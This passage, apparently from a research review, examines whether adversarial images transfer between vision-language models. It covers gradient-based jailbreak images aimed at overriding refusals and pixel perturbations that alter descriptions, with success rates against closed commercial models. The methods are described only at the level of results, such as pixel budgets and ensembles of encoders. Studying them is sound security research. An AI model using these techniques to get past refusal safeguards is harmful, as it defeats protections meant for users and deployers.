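Image attacks can also fail to transfer from a model that has no separate projector. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) studied Chameleon, a model trained on images and text together from the start. It converts each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary and processes them like words. They made attack images on the 7-billion-parameter version and tested them on the 30-billion version and on LLaVA-1.6, which has a projector. The table shows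 how often the models complied with 80 harmful requests.

| Attack made on Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.8% |
| Image | 0% | 10.0% |
| Text, optimised on 1 request | 2.5% | 21.3% |
| Text, optimised on 10 requests | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Text, optimised on 20 requests | 5.0% | 7.5% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the adversarial images succeeded on 8 of 80 requests, compared with 7 without an attack. Two of the three versions of the text attack did much better, but the third did slightly worse than no attack. No attack succeeded on Chameleon-30B, so the 0% success rate for images there is only weak evidence about images in particular.

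The conversion of images into tokens has no useful gradient, so Rando and colleagues used two smooth approximations of it, which produced two kinds of adversarial image. Both kinds worked on the source model, Chameleon-7B, for about 70% of requests when it used the approximation. When it used its normal conversion, one kind dropped to 0% and the other to 47.5%. That the first kind failed on other models is not evidence about transfer, because those images did not work on the unmodified source either. The second kind is a fairer test, and it also reached only 0% and 10.0% on the other two models.

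A projector therefore does not seem necessary for image attacks to fail to transfer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the Chameleon models also represent images too differently for transfer, but they studied only models with projectors.

### Images that change a model's description

Other researchers have made image perturbations that do transfer, by aiming to change how a model describes a picture. Gupta and colleagues cite *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) as one example. Two papers from 2026 report results for recent commercial models.

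In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) paired each of 1,000 photographs with an unrelated one. They changed each pixel value of the first photograph by at most 16 brightness steps, so that open image encoders represented it more like the second. The target model then described both pictures, and GPT-4o rated how similar the descriptions were on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack counted as successful if the rating was above 0.5.

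| Target model | Attack made on one encoder | Attack made on three encoders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 50.8% |

On 100 of the pairs, several older methods succeeded at most 1% of the time against the closed models. This low rate shows that the judge seldom counted unrelated descriptions as similar. Versions of the three models that reason before answering were about as vulnerable as the ordinary ones.

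Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used five source encoders with the same pixel budget and a similar test. Their attack succeeded 75.0% of the time on average across six closed models. In August 2026 they tried it on five newer models, and it succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, with rates from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

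If an attack makes the encoder give the altered photograph exactly the same vectors as the second photograph, the projector and language model receive identical input, and the model must respond to both pictures in the same way. This holds for every model that uses the encoder, whatever its projector or language model. Real attacks match the vectors only approximately, and the closed models' encoders are secret. For the attack to transfer, those encoders must respond to some of the same patterns as the open ones, as separately trained image classifiers often do.

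The improvement from one encoder to three resembles the gain Liu and colleagues got from attacking several image classifiers at once. An attack on one encoder can rely on patterns that no other encoder uses. Yang and Zhou looked for this effect in six encoders trained on images and text in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026). They perturbed photographs so that an encoder matched them more closely to the name of a chosen class, then measured how far the same change moved a separately trained classifier towards that class.

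For ordinary CLIP, how well a perturbation worked on the encoder did not predict its effect on the classifier, with rank correlations between −0.04 and 0. For adversarially trained versions of CLIP, the correlations were 0.24 to 0.51. At budgets of 16 and 64 brightness steps, perturbations made on these versions also moved the classifier further towards the chosen class than those made on ordinary CLIP. None clearly matched the effect of blending the photograph equally with a real picture of that class, although the three best results were too close to it to tell whether they fell short.

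### Which differences matter

The attacks that failed and those that succeeded differ in several ways at once.

| | Schaeffer and colleagues | Rando and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues, Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Override refusals | Override refusals | Change the description to that of another picture |
| Each image must work with | Any harmful request | One request, or any | A request to describe the picture |
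| Largest change per pixel value | None stated | No limit | 16 brightness steps |
| Source | One to eight complete models | One complete model | One to five image encoders |
| Transfer | Only to near-identical models | Almost none | 44.5% to 82.2% on closed models, with three or five encoders |

Schaeffer and colleagues found that sharing an image encoder did not help images that override refusals transfer between models. Attacks that change how a model describes an image don't seem to need an identical encoder either. Yuan and colleagues tried such attacks on six open models, with encoders from several families, and succeeded 28.0% to 87.1% of the time, depending on the model. Part of the lowest rate, for Gemma 3 27B, comes from the test itself, because even methods that failed on almost every other model scored 9% to 16% on this one.

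**Universality.** Gupta and colleagues suggest that an image may be more brittle if it has to work with every request. But the images Rando and colleagues made for individual requests did not transfer either. Gupta and colleagues' universal pixel perturbations transferred well between image classifiers, though they had to work across different pictures rather than different requests. The successful attacks on descriptions used a new perturbation for each photograph, so they do not show whether one perturbation could change the descriptions of many photographs.

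The failed attacks could change the image without limit, so a tight budget cannot have caused their failure. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that too much freedom might have caused it, but they did not repeat their experiment with a small budget. Yang and Zhou limited the changes in their experiment and found that larger budgets moved the independent classifier further. At a budget of 4 brightness steps, the effect was close to zero for all six encoders.

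Whether an attack transfers depends partly on the attack method. Jia and colleagues compared several attacks with the same goal, budget and source encoders. Two older methods succeeded less than 1% of the time on the closed models, compared with 75.0% for the new one. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that no transferable perturbation exists. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not rule out transferable attacks and lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated ones.

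None of these experiments changed only the attack's goal, and the two goals have different standards of success. A description can count as a success if it shares the main subject of the chosen picture, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues required replies that were both harmful and useful. Their survey of earlier work shows that attacks with goals other than overriding a refusal do not always transfer. Zhao and colleagues reported that attacks aimed at a chosen output transferred, but Luo and colleagues found that attacks with a similar aim did not.

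An attack's goal could plausibly affect whether it transfers. Models trained to describe photographs must all respond to patterns that distinguish a dog from a boat, so an attack that adds such patterns can transfer between them. But language models learn to refuse mainly from text, and training on ordinary captioned photographs does little to make the same image patterns weaken refusal in different models. Two models could therefore describe pictures almost identically but have unrelated pixel gradients for refusal, much as networks can learn different frequencies for the same addition task. Measuring the pixel gradients for both description and refusal in the same pair of models would test this.
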